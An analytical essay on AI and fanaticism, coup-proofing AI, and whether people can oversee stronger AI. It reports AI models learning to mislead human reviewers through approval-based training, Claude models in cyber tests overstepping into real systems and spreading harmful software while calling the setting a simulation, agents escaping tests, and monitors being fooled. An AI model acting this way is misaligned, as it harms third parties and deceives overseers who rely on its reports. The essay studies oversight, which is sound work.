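**His wishes after ideal reflection.** Here the AI does what he would want if he knew more, thought longer and were more like the person he wishes he were. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, proposed a well-known version called "coherent extrapolated volition". This may not be safer. Most people hope that reflection would make them wiser and kinder, but the leader may wish to be more devout and less open to doubt. It would also be agony for him to learn that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities and that his enemies had largely been right. An AI that cared about his interests might spare him this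 by making the world look the way he believes it is.

*David Althaus's Shortform* had already suggested that some fanatics would see giving up their beliefs as the greatest possible evil, and would use AI to make reality fit those beliefs instead. People have tried this without AI. Yigal Amir assassinated Israel's prime minister in 1995, apparently in part to make predictions in the Torah come true.

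This part of the argument is less certain than it looks. The essay infers what the leader would want from how he has lived, but he made those choices while believing that God required them. If he tortures people only because he thinks God commands it, he would have no reason to continue once he learned that there was no such command. The outcome depends on whether he values the belief for its own sake, and on whether the AI lets him learn the facts before it asks what he wants. Althaus and his co-authors think it may be possible to design a procedure that does this, and that some fanatics might agree to it. Fanatics might agree because they are certain they are right, and so should expect more knowledge to confirm their beliefs.

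Yudkowsky once argued that a terrorist group wise enough to build an aligned superintelligence might also have the humility to aim it at something better than the group's own commandments. But a group could steal the technology without gaining that wisdom, and fanatical regimes have built rockets and nuclear weapons without becoming humbler.

**Fixed principles.** The AI could instead follow a written set of principles, no matter who is using it. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly this way. An AI with decent principles would refuse to hunt unbelievers, so this is the most promising of the three targets. But people could also write bad principles, and an AI that faithfully followed *Mein Kampf* would be a disaster.

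### How many people would create a hell?

Many fanatics want their enemies to suffer as well as lose. Advanced AI might let them inflict extreme suffering on a vast scale and at little cost, perhaps on digital minds or on people whom it kept alive. To find out how common such wishes are, Althaus and his co-authors surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries and analysed the answers of 1,084. They called a participant's answers "consistent and concerning" if the person did all of the following:

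1. agreed that if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever;
2. chose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain;
3. said that at least 1% of the world's people deserve unbearable pain forever.

In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% of participants met all three conditions, as did 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. One per cent of humanity is more than 80 million people, so these participants had in mind far more people than a few dictators.

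The analysis kept only people who passed two attention checks, said they had answered honestly and gave a plausible age. Participants also estimated what share of humanity deserves an extremely happy life and, later, what share deserves unbearable pain forever. The analysis excluded anyone whose two figures totaled more than 110%. About 35% of the original participants remained overall, but only 13% in Pakistan.

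Even after this filtering, many answers were inconsistent. In Pakistan, 51% of the remaining participants agreed that we should create hell, but only 25% also chose "Forever", and fewer than half of those also thought that at least 1% of people deserved it. The combined measure is therefore much better than any single question. A stricter filter, which left 748 people, gave similar but slightly less punitive results.

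These figures probably still overstate how many people would really do it. Participants in paid online surveys often hurry, and may read a question about punishing evil people as asking whether they are against evil. A believer who agrees that we should create hell might only mean that hell is just. Both Christianity and Islam reserve this judgement for God, and according to the essay, no serious theologian is known to have proposed that humans build a hell. Comparisons between countries are even less reliable, because the samples were not representative and averaged only about 180 people per country. Chance alone could shift a figure of 12% by about 5 points either way.

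Wanting to create hell correlated modestly with fanatical answers to several questions. The correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.37, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so many people who gave a punitive answer were not especially fanatical.

People seldom act on abstract opinions, which is normally a good reason to worry less about them. The essay argues, however, that powerful enough AI might make carrying out a wish as easy as answering a survey. That is a fair point about anyone who controls such a system, but we can't learn who that will be from a survey of the public.

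### Leaders and followers

The debunking experiments give some hope, since conversations with AI weakened conspiracy beliefs even among people who considered those beliefs important. But a fanatic may have much more to lose by changing his mind than someone who stops believing that NASA faked the moon landings. He may lose his friends, his income and his purpose in life, and if he has killed for the cause, he has to see himself as a murderer.

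Followers often have less to give up. Fanatical movements include opportunists, people who go along with the group, and lonely people who want meaning and certainty. Some Nazi party members may have joined with fairly mild antisemitic views and adopted harsher ones because doing so helped their careers and dissent was dangerous. Such followers might welcome a private conversation with a well-informed chatbot, though those who joined for company would also need new friends. Even people deep inside a movement sometimes turn against it. Aimen Dean, who belonged to a strict Islamic study group that banned *The Smurfs* as a Western plot, later spied on al-Qaeda for British intelligence.

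The followers who most need an honest chatbot may be unable to get one. The Taliban have cut off the internet in large parts of Afghanistan to "prevent immorality". A more sophisticated regime could offer its own chatbot, which would patiently defend the official creed and be well informed about everything else.

Changing followers' minds protects others only while leaders need followers. Hitler needed voters, soldiers, railway staff and informers. If AI can do the work of soldiers and informers, a leader may be able to manage without followers who have lost faith. Changing minds is therefore most likely to protect people before such systems exist.

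### Why fanatics tend to lose

Fanatics have serious weaknesses. They reject evidence that conflicts with their creed, which harms their own cause. Nazi Germany's hostility to "Jewish physics" contributed to the failure of its nuclear programme, and Islamic State wasted resources holding Dabiq, a town of little strategic value, because of a prophecy about a final battle there. Fanatics also struggle to keep allies because they tend to see other fanatics as enemies and moderates as corrupt.

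AI could make these weaknesses more damaging. A regime that trains its AI to repeat dogma may get worse advice than a rival that wants the truth. But fanatical regimes have often let engineers think freely about weapons while enforcing dogma everywhere else, which is how Nazi Germany built the V-2 rocket. They have also stolen technology from more open societies. A regime could do both with AI by stealing a leading model and letting it reason honestly about war while using it to spread dogma to the public. Bad judgement also takes time to ruin a country, so if a fanatical government obtained AI that gave it a decisive advantage early, its rivals might not benefit from their better judgement in time.

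Estimates of the long-term danger differ widely. Stephen Clare, writing for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, put the chance that a totalitarian regime will control the whole world indefinitely at about 1 in 30,000. Althaus thinks there may be more than a 1% chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime will permanently control a substantial part of humanity's future and cause suffering on an enormous scale. Both estimates can be right, because a regime can last without ruling everyone. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its weapons deter other countries from intervening. Althaus also points out that autocracies, which produce perhaps 20–25% of the world's economic output, often cooperate. Both estimates are personal judgements that nobody has a good way to check.

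### Creeds or power?

Some critics think the essay looks for danger in the wrong place. One, an Indonesian student of sociology, replied that ideologies can also do great harm when they seem moderate and rational to the people who hold them. In 1965–66, the Indonesian army and its allies killed between 500,000 and 1 million people in an anti-communist purge, with encouragement and intelligence support from Western governments that presented themselves as defenders of freedom.

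Althaus and his co-authors respond that fanatical anti-communism lay behind Western support for the killings, and that liberal democracies violate their own principles when they commit such crimes. Liberal democracies also have the advantage of courts, elections and a free press, which can expose and correct their crimes. But communists can likewise say that Stalin violated their principles. If every mass killing by a moderate government counts as a lapse into fanaticism, the claim that fanatics do most of the killing becomes true by definition. The data have a similar problem. They exclude the famines in British India because nobody intended them, but officials' faith in free markets made those famines worse, which is the kind of harm a confident mainstream ideology can cause.

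This criticism matters for AI because the people who build it are more likely to be confident moderates than open fanatics. The essay is partly addressed to effective altruists, and it admits that their movement could become fanatical. Someone who thinks trillions of future lives depend on their project may come to feel that any means are justified.

Another critic argued that unequal power does more harm than any creed. The Mongols conquered much of Asia because they fought better, and European colonisers overwhelmed peoples with weaker weapons. Althaus answered that extreme inequality of power can also bring peace, as it did between major states when American power was at its height after 1990, so the values of whoever is strongest matter most. The critic replied that values change and nobody can guarantee that a benevolent ruler will stay benevolent.

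A simple example shows what each side gets right. Suppose that anyone who might control advanced AI has an independent 5% chance of being a fanatic. If one person controls all of it, there is a 5% chance that a fanatic controls everything. If ten people control a tenth each, the chance that at least one of them is a fanatic is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

On average, fanatics control 5% of the power whether one person holds it all or ten people share it. Spreading power out makes it extremely unlikely that a fanatic controls everything, but much more likely that a fanatic controls something. This is a good trade if the other nine can stop him from tormenting the people under his control, but much less attractive if each of the ten can do as he likes behind defences that nobody can break.

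### Blocking a seizure of power

Until now, anyone who wanted to seize a country has needed officers to pass on orders, soldiers to obey them and officials to keep the government running, and any of these people could refuse. If AI systems did most of this work, a plotter would need far fewer people to cooperate.

Researchers at Forethought have described two ways a small group could gain this kind of control. A developer could secretly train a widely used system to be loyal to one person, or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves. Others might try this too, but the essay argues that fanatics are readier to use violence and would do more harm if they succeeded. They would also be hard to remove. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and it took foreign armies to end Nazi and Khmer Rouge rule. AI surveillance would make a successful uprising even less likely.

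The proposed defences deal with each step. Developers would train models to refuse to help with a coup, even if the company's chief executive or a head of government asked. They would publish the principles their models follow, and auditors would check the models for hidden loyalties. More people would have access to the strongest systems, so that no small group had a monopoly. Better security would make models harder to steal, and export controls on advanced chips would make it harder for fanatical regimes to build their own.

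These measures partly conflict. Wider access reduces the risk of a monopoly, but it also makes it easier for fanatics to obtain a capable system. Refusals depend on security, because someone who steals a model can retrain it to obey. Some measures also require companies and governments to limit their own power, and those most tempted to seize more power have the least reason to agree.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* also proposes making AI truthful, compassionate and willing to cooperate, so that it resists fanaticism. Developers could write these traits into a model's principles, choose human raters who do not reward hatred, and test the finished model for fanatical tendencies. The essay advises against simply removing *Mein Kampf* and similar books from the training material. A model needs to understand an ideology to argue against it, and a developer used to removing bad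 ideas might start removing any it disliked.

An AI adviser with such a character might steer even a fanatical user towards the truth. But a dictator who dislikes its advice can replace it with an adviser that flatters him. Truth-seeking advisers would therefore help most if all the leading models had a similar character and nobody could easily retrain them. Developers are far from achieving that uniformity, as Grok's praise of Hitler showed.

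### Who would choose the principles?

AI companies currently write most of the principles for their own models. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that the task is to find a fair process for choosing an AI's values, rather than to discover the one true moral theory. Most people can accept a fair process that sometimes goes against them, but fanatics can't because they want their own values to win.

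A worldwide vote would be fair in one sense, but it might not produce a truth-seeking AI. In the World Values Survey of 2017–2022, over 90% of people in Pakistan and over half in Iran agreed that religion is always right when it conflicts with science. About 30% of Americans say they would side with their religion in such a conflict. People who give these answers are not necessarily fanatics, but they might well vote for an AI that protects their faith from evidence against it.

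Excluding fanatics from the vote would require someone to identify them. The essay concedes that most existing tests for malevolent personality traits are almost useless for screening powerful people, and that a cheat-proof test for fanaticism would take a long time to develop. The label is also easy to abuse, because a government that could bar fanatics from decisions about AI would soon be tempted to apply it to its opponents.

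People may find it easier to agree on which acts to ban than on which people to ban. Althaus and his co-authors suggest a universal ban on deliberately inflicting extreme suffering on any unwilling being that can feel it. Devout believers, atheists, socialists and libertarians could all accept this without agreeing on much else, and nobody would have to judge what anyone believes. The ban would still need enforcement, and the people who first controlled superintelligent AI would have the most say over whether it applied to them.

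## Can fallible people oversee AI that is more capable than they are?

Somebody has to check that an AI system follows its principles, whoever chose them. Sceptics argue that ordinary human failings will weaken this oversight just as it becomes most important. People may approve work because it looks right, or defer to a system whose judgment seems better than theirs. Organisations make careless mistakes, and competition gives them reasons to hurry. These failures have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with the others.

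### Wrong answers that look right

Developers use human approval both to train AI systems and to judge whether the training worked. If training teaches a model to win approval for wrong answers, the people who check it will think it has improved. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens.

The researchers trained two small language models, one to answer questions about long texts and one to write computer programs, using scores meant to imitate human reviewers. For the reading questions, the score was based either on people's ratings of similar answers or on the general preferences of chatbot users. There were too few human ratings of programs, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because they had seen that reviewers mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

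Forty-five people then judged answers from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for a reading question with two possible answers and ten minutes for a program, and they earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and source of the training score | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Reviewers' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
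|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers became hardly any more accurate, but reviewers approved more of them. In the first row, reviewers ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two possible answers, so they would have done better tossing a coin. Their effort had not dropped. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both times, and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them.

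Before training, the reading model often revealed its errors by contradicting itself or inventing irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented statistics and quotations were more convincing. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so reviewers had to rely on their own tests, which faulty programs often passed.

Wen and colleagues also trained models using feedback on whether their answers were correct. Those models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled reviewers far less often. The problem therefore seems to come from rewarding approval, and better feedback can reduce it, at least for tasks where someone can establish the right answer.

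These models were small even for 2024, and an unhurried expert would have caught more of their mistakes. But Wen and colleagues point out that much of the feedback developers collect comes from anonymous users who may spend only a minute on it. A later study, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), found a similar pattern in other tasks. After training on feedback, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating. In a marketplace test, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and "paltering", which means misleading people with literally true statements. These results measure how often the model used misleading language, not how often people were misled, so they are weaker evidence about oversight than the reviewers' mistakes in the earlier study.

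### Deferring to the machine

A reviewer may also accept an answer without properly examining it because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it.

In an experiment described in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI system's estimate and could revise their own. The researchers looked at whether each estimate fell above or below 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments, experts moved their estimate to the AI's side of that threshold. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38.

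The researchers found a 7% rate of automation bias (38 of 560 cases). This understates how persuasive the wrong advice was, because the 560 cases include those in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so wrong advice could not have overturned a correct judgement. Time pressure did not make experts abandon correct judgements more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

Radiologists deferred much more often in an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven of them rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell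 from 79.7% to 19.8%.

The pathologists may have been swayed less because they had already made their own estimates, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure. If that is the reason, asking reviewers for a judgement before they see the AI's answer would be an easy safeguard.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI. That is a bad sign for oversight, because checking a long piece of expert work takes far more effort than approving it.

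People may check AI's advice more carefully in their real jobs than in experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it tested experts on tasks from their own work, while five of the nine that did tested online workers with no stake in the result. Studies that gave experts realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of the bias. Experiments on online workers therefore probably exaggerate the problem among professionals, but people paid to rate AI answers may be more like those online workers than like professionals.

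Deferring to AI is often sensible. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision far more likely, while wrong advice pushed accuracy below what people achieved alone. Someone who is right 80% of the time will make fewer mistakes by always accepting the answers of a system that is right 95% of the time. But their review adds nothing, because they will catch none of the system's errors.

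*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 106 experiments on people working with AI. When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together usually did better than either alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person usually made the results worse than if the AI had worked alone. A human check could still be worth having if it prevented a rare disaster, which average accuracy would barely reflect.

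### When more reviewers make things worse

An obvious remedy is to ask several people. Suppose three reviewers vote independently on whether an answer is correct, and each is right with probability *p*. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$P(\text{majority right}) = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

If each reviewer is right 70% of the time, this gives 0.343 + 0.441, or about 78%, so the group does better than any of its members. Now suppose an error is so convincing that each reviewer is right only 40% of the time. The result is 0.064 + 0.288, or about 35%, and the group does worse than one person would. Adding more reviewers widens the gap:

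| Each reviewer is right | One reviewer | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 70% | 78% | 92% |
| 40% of the time | 40% | 35% | 25% |

A figure of 40% is plausible. In the first row of Wen and colleagues' results, reviewers recognised 59% of wrong answers before the training and 35% afterwards. At those rates, a majority of three independent reviewers would have caught a wrong answer 63% of the time before the training and only 28% afterwards.

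Real reviewers are not independent, because an argument that fools one of them will often fool the others. In the extreme case, they all make the same judgement every time, and a hundred reviewers are no better than one. A manager who heard that all hundred had approved a report would probably still trust it more than if one person had, even though the other 99 added no information.

### Tests that reached the real internet

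Oversight can also fail because nobody checked a setting. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that a misconfiguration had left an internet connection open during some tests of its Claude models' hacking skills. The models had instructions to break into fictional targets in a simulation that was supposed to have no internet access, but they broke into real organisations' systems. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents. In September Anthropic added a fourth and published a much fuller assessment of the models' behaviour.

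The human errors were ordinary. Anthropic and the outside company that built the tests had misunderstood each other about internet access, and neither checked the connections before starting. Nobody monitored the tests in real time, although each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of work by the model. The earliest incident happened in January, but Anthropic did not look for such cases until July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. Anthropic's first search, which relied on AI agents, missed the January incident. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions either.

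These errors explain how the models reached the internet, but not why they continued despite evidence that it was real. Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called the setting a simulation, despite considerable evidence to the contrary. When researchers re-ran parts of the test with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

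Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real, but in most re-runs it continued. Anthropic faults this conduct for "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, and for recklessness in pursuit of the task. Biased reasoning closely resembles motivated reasoning in people.

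Anthropic found no sign that the models tried to hide their actions or pursued any goal beyond the exercise. It also believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Newer models do better but still need isolation. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

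Anthropic also made a mistake in its investigation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, largely because the models had written that they thought everything was simulated. In September it withdrew that verdict and said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their own statements. Skilled investigators had accepted a plausible explanation from the systems they were investigating. The new verdict is more credible partly because it is less convenient for the company. METR, which evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate independently.

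### How rivalry shortens the checks

Careful testing takes time, and a developer that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. Governments face similar pressure from rival countries.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. According to Your AI Reference (2026), which credits the Council on Foreign Relations, officials withdrew that draft because they feared it would make the United States less competitive with China. The shorter window makes it harder to achieve the order's aim, which the Council describes as giving defenders time to find and repair software weaknesses before attackers can use the same models. The Council thinks this will be difficult because repairs are often slow.

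This is the clearest sign in the dispute that rivalry weakened a check, but the account of the officials' motives is second-hand. The same government soon became much stricter, so its fear of China evidently did not always outweigh its fear of what the models could do. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, which removed them from public use. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

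The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that review is now voluntary in name only, since every company has seen what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. Just Security points out that the order expressly says it creates no licensing system, and that courts would quickly block one that had no legal basis. Both can be correct, because a company may seek approval that no law requires if it expects to suffer for going ahead without it.

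RANE (2026), a company that analyses political risk, reports that OpenAI complied but objected to making such reviews permanent. RANE warns that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. Anthropic wants alignment and security research to advance faster than AI's capabilities, and it supports "a coordinated, verifiable approach" to pacing development. Coordination matters because competitors can catch up with a company that slows down alone. These statements are only indirect evidence about how rivalry affects testing, because a company that had cut its tests short to beat a competitor would have little reason to announce it.

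The review is hard for outsiders to check. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had finalised its rules in August without publishing them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that the large companies had read the rules while open-source developers were mostly left out. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare, noted that the public still did not know which models the rules cover or who may see them. Conner's article for the Center for American Progress warns that a president could secretly favour companies or political allies. Without published rules, outsiders could not easily tell whether a decision was made out of caution or favouritism.

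That month the White House and several leading companies also announced a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it in many respects as a step towards self-regulation. A shared standard could reduce the pressure to cut corners if every serious competitor followed it, but a voluntary standard does not bind a company that decides to race.

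### Can two arguing AI systems help a weaker judge?

People do not have to check a more capable system unaided. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using AI debate:

1. A person asks a question that has two possible answers.
2. Two copies of an AI system each defend one answer and attack the other's arguments.
3. A human judge reads the debate and chooses a winner.
4. Developers reward the winning side in training, so the system learns to argue in whatever way wins.

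The judge may be unable to answer the question alone, but can look at the points where the two sides disagree. If one debater invents a statistic, the other has a strong reason to expose it. The method assumes that the truth gives a debater an advantage with this judge. If judges prefer confidence or a familiar conclusion, training will reward debaters for those instead. AI has already proved more persuasive than champion human debaters, so such a weakness could matter a great deal.

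Irving and Amanda Askell argued in 2019 that whether debate works is therefore partly a question about people, which AI researchers need social scientists to answer. Later experiments gave debate some support. They usually compared it with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer and is wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate helped human judges supervise unreliable experts. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that judges gave more truthful answers when debaters were more persuasive, but became less accurate with a stronger single adviser because they agreed with it more often.

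However, it is easy to do better than an adviser that is wrong half the time, because people who always accept its answers will be right only half the time. People usually consult AI systems that are right much more often. Recchia and colleagues therefore gave 192 people difficult questions on which a version of GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and told them it was usually but not always correct. All participants could question the model, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers.

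Reading both sides made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but it gave them no overall advantage. Simple arithmetic shows why it is hard to gain one. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and reviewers correct a share *c* of its wrong answers but spoil a share *f* of its right ones, accuracy changes by

$$(1-a)\,c - a\,f$$

Suppose reviewers correct half of an AI's wrong answers. If the AI is right 75% of the time, they improve the result as long as they wrongly change fewer than about 17% of its right answers. That limit falls to about 2.6% when the AI is right 95% of the time, and to about 0.5% at 99%. Reviewers who improve today's results may therefore make a more accurate system's results worse, even if their own skill doesn't change. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, though. If a wrong answer could release a dangerous product and a needless objection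 wastes an hour, many false alarms are acceptable.

The result for a single pair of arguments shows that a fair test of debate has to compare it with simply trusting the AI, which is what a busy judge would otherwise do. It does not show that debate fails in its full form, which has several rounds of argument and rebuttal.

### AI as a checker

Another approach is for AI to help people check an answer by finding errors, writing tests or reading records that nobody has time to read. This assumes that people can recognise a valid criticism when they see it. They often can when the criticism is of a faulty calculation, but when it is of a proposed economic policy, they may find the criticism and the reply equally convincing.

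In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people read long answers from GPT-4 and checked them online. One group also had guidance from GPT-4 on how to do the research, which gave no overall advantage. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Looking for evidence does not help much if people mainly notice what agrees with the answer they have just read.

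In earlier, more hopeful work, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people working with a language model answered difficult questions better than either could alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a simpler explanation than skilful cross-examination, which was that people could answer the questions they already knew about and rely on the model for the rest. On factual questions, people were less likely to be right when the conversation went beyond one exchange. The advantage of combining people's knowledge with the model's will shrink as models come to know nearly everything their users know.

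An AI checker can also make the same mistake as a person. After the incidents, Anthropic tested several automated monitors on the records. One type, which reads a model's written reasoning, caught all the incidents except the one involving Mythos 5, which it would have missed because it accepted the model's reasoning that the setting was simulated. Anthropic's new monitors that block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably. Using different checkers is therefore safer than using one, provided they do not all rely on the same evidence.

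That evidence may be getting worse. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, studies how easily monitors can catch an AI system doing something undesirable. In *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), its researchers drew on 25 interviews with experts to warn that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode unless somebody acted. That December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than expected. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) stresses that developers depend on monitoring because they still cannot guarantee that their systems will behave as intended.

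### Institutions with fallible members

No member of an institution has to be an excellent judge if its rules make up for their mistakes. Suppose the three reviewers who each recognise a convincing error only 40% of the time stop voting by majority, and a single objection is enough to hold an answer back for closer study. The chance that at least one of them objects is

$$1 - 0.6^3 \approx 78\%$$

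compared with 35% under majority rule. If each also objects needlessly to 30% of correct answers, the group will hold back about 66% of those as well. That would be absurd for routine office work but may be reasonable for a decision that nobody can reverse. The rule assumes that reviewers notice different things and are free to object. If the same argument fools all of them, or if objecting damages their careers, the extra protection disappears.

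Institutions can also learn from each other's mistakes. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and within three days of the announcement Anthropic had found its first three incidents. Its later inquiry corrected its first verdict, and METR will examine both. Every participant was fallible, but publishing one organisation's mistake helped expose another's. This worked only because the damage was limited and the records survived. If a mistake caused irreversible harm, a later correction would come too late.

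Something similar happened at UK AISI, which reported in August that AI agents it had deliberately given internet access for a test had acted against real people, beyond the limits of their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. The institute was ready to resume most of the work by 1 October, about eight weeks after reporting the incident. A public institute with no product to sell can pause its work much more easily than a company whose competitors release a new model in the meantime.

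## Can better judgement arrive as fast as AI power?

UK AISI's eight-week pause was quick for a public body, but an institution can respond sensibly to every mistake and still fall behind AI progress. If the pace that METR reported in November 2026 held throughout the pause, the tasks that leading AI models could complete grew about 40% longer while the institute fixed its tests.

### Wisdom before power

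Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, two writers on AI risk, proposed "differential intellectual progress", which means giving knowledge that reduces risk priority over knowledge that increases it. On this view, work on AI safety should outpace work on AI capabilities. Brian Tomasik applied the idea to society more broadly in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013). He imagines people in the Middle Ages developing technology so fast that they come close to building general AI. Their beliefs and institutions would have improved along the way, but they would have missed centuries of learning about politics and tolerance, and would probably have made worse decisions about AI than we will.

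The argument depends on whether wisdom comes partly from time. Suppose a society gains one unit of wisdom from each technological step and one from each year of experience, and AI is 20 steps away. It would reach AI with 40 units at one step a year, but only 30 at two steps a year. If wisdom came from technology alone, speed would make no difference. Tomasik admits that growth can also make people wiser, for example by increasing trade and making war less likely. He also notes that armies could use better forecasting, which would indirectly speed up technology.

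The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu were more pessimistic in *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008) and *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They argued that harming people is usually easier than helping them. Any driver could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but hardly anyone gets a daily chance to save as many. New knowledge gives more people the means to do great harm, while our moral instincts, which evolved in small groups, improve much more slowly.

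If each of *N* people with access to a weapon has an independent chance *p* of using it, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

If *p* is one in 100,000, the risk is about 0.1% when 100 people have access and about 10% when 10,000 do. If access then spreads to 100,000 people while moral progress halves *p*, the risk still rises to 39%. Persson and Savulescu concluded that it was urgent to research ways of improving people's morals, perhaps with drugs or genetic changes, and that making people cleverer without also improving their morals could be dangerous.

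The philosopher John Harris objected that a lot of immorality comes from false beliefs and prejudice, which reason and education can reduce. If he is right, better knowledge is itself a moral improvement. The debunking experiments give him some support, since people who disliked Jews rated them more warmly after a chatbot argued against an antisemitic conspiracy theory. But his objection applies better to ordinary prejudice than to the rare person who understands the facts and wants to kill people anyway.

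### How fast is AI's power growing?

METR measures AI progress by time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's horizon as the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve that can be written as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

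where *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the model's horizon and *k* measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. A horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean that the model works for 27 hours, or that anyone can rely on it for a 27-hour task. If *k* is 0.86, for instance, such a model succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about five and a half hours. For 99% reliability, the tasks would have to be about eight minutes long, if the curve still held that far out.

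In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

Suppose governments take 18 months to agree on a rule for AI. If horizons double every *T* months and the rule takes *D* months, they grow in the meantime by a factor of

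$$2^{D/T} = 2^{18/3.6} = 2^5 = 32$$

Officials who began with 27-hour models in mind would finish with models whose horizon was 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work.

The human times behind these figures are partly guesses. According to Antipov (2026), in *ИИ уже обгоняет программистов. Но есть одна проблема, которую не решить кодом*, METR added 36 hard tasks to 222 older ones, and for 31 of the 36 specialists estimated how long a person would need. Errors in these times affect the horizons more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which would put the 18-month growth between about 23 and 47 times. A plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3, but at the present pace models'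 horizons would grow by that factor in little more than four months.

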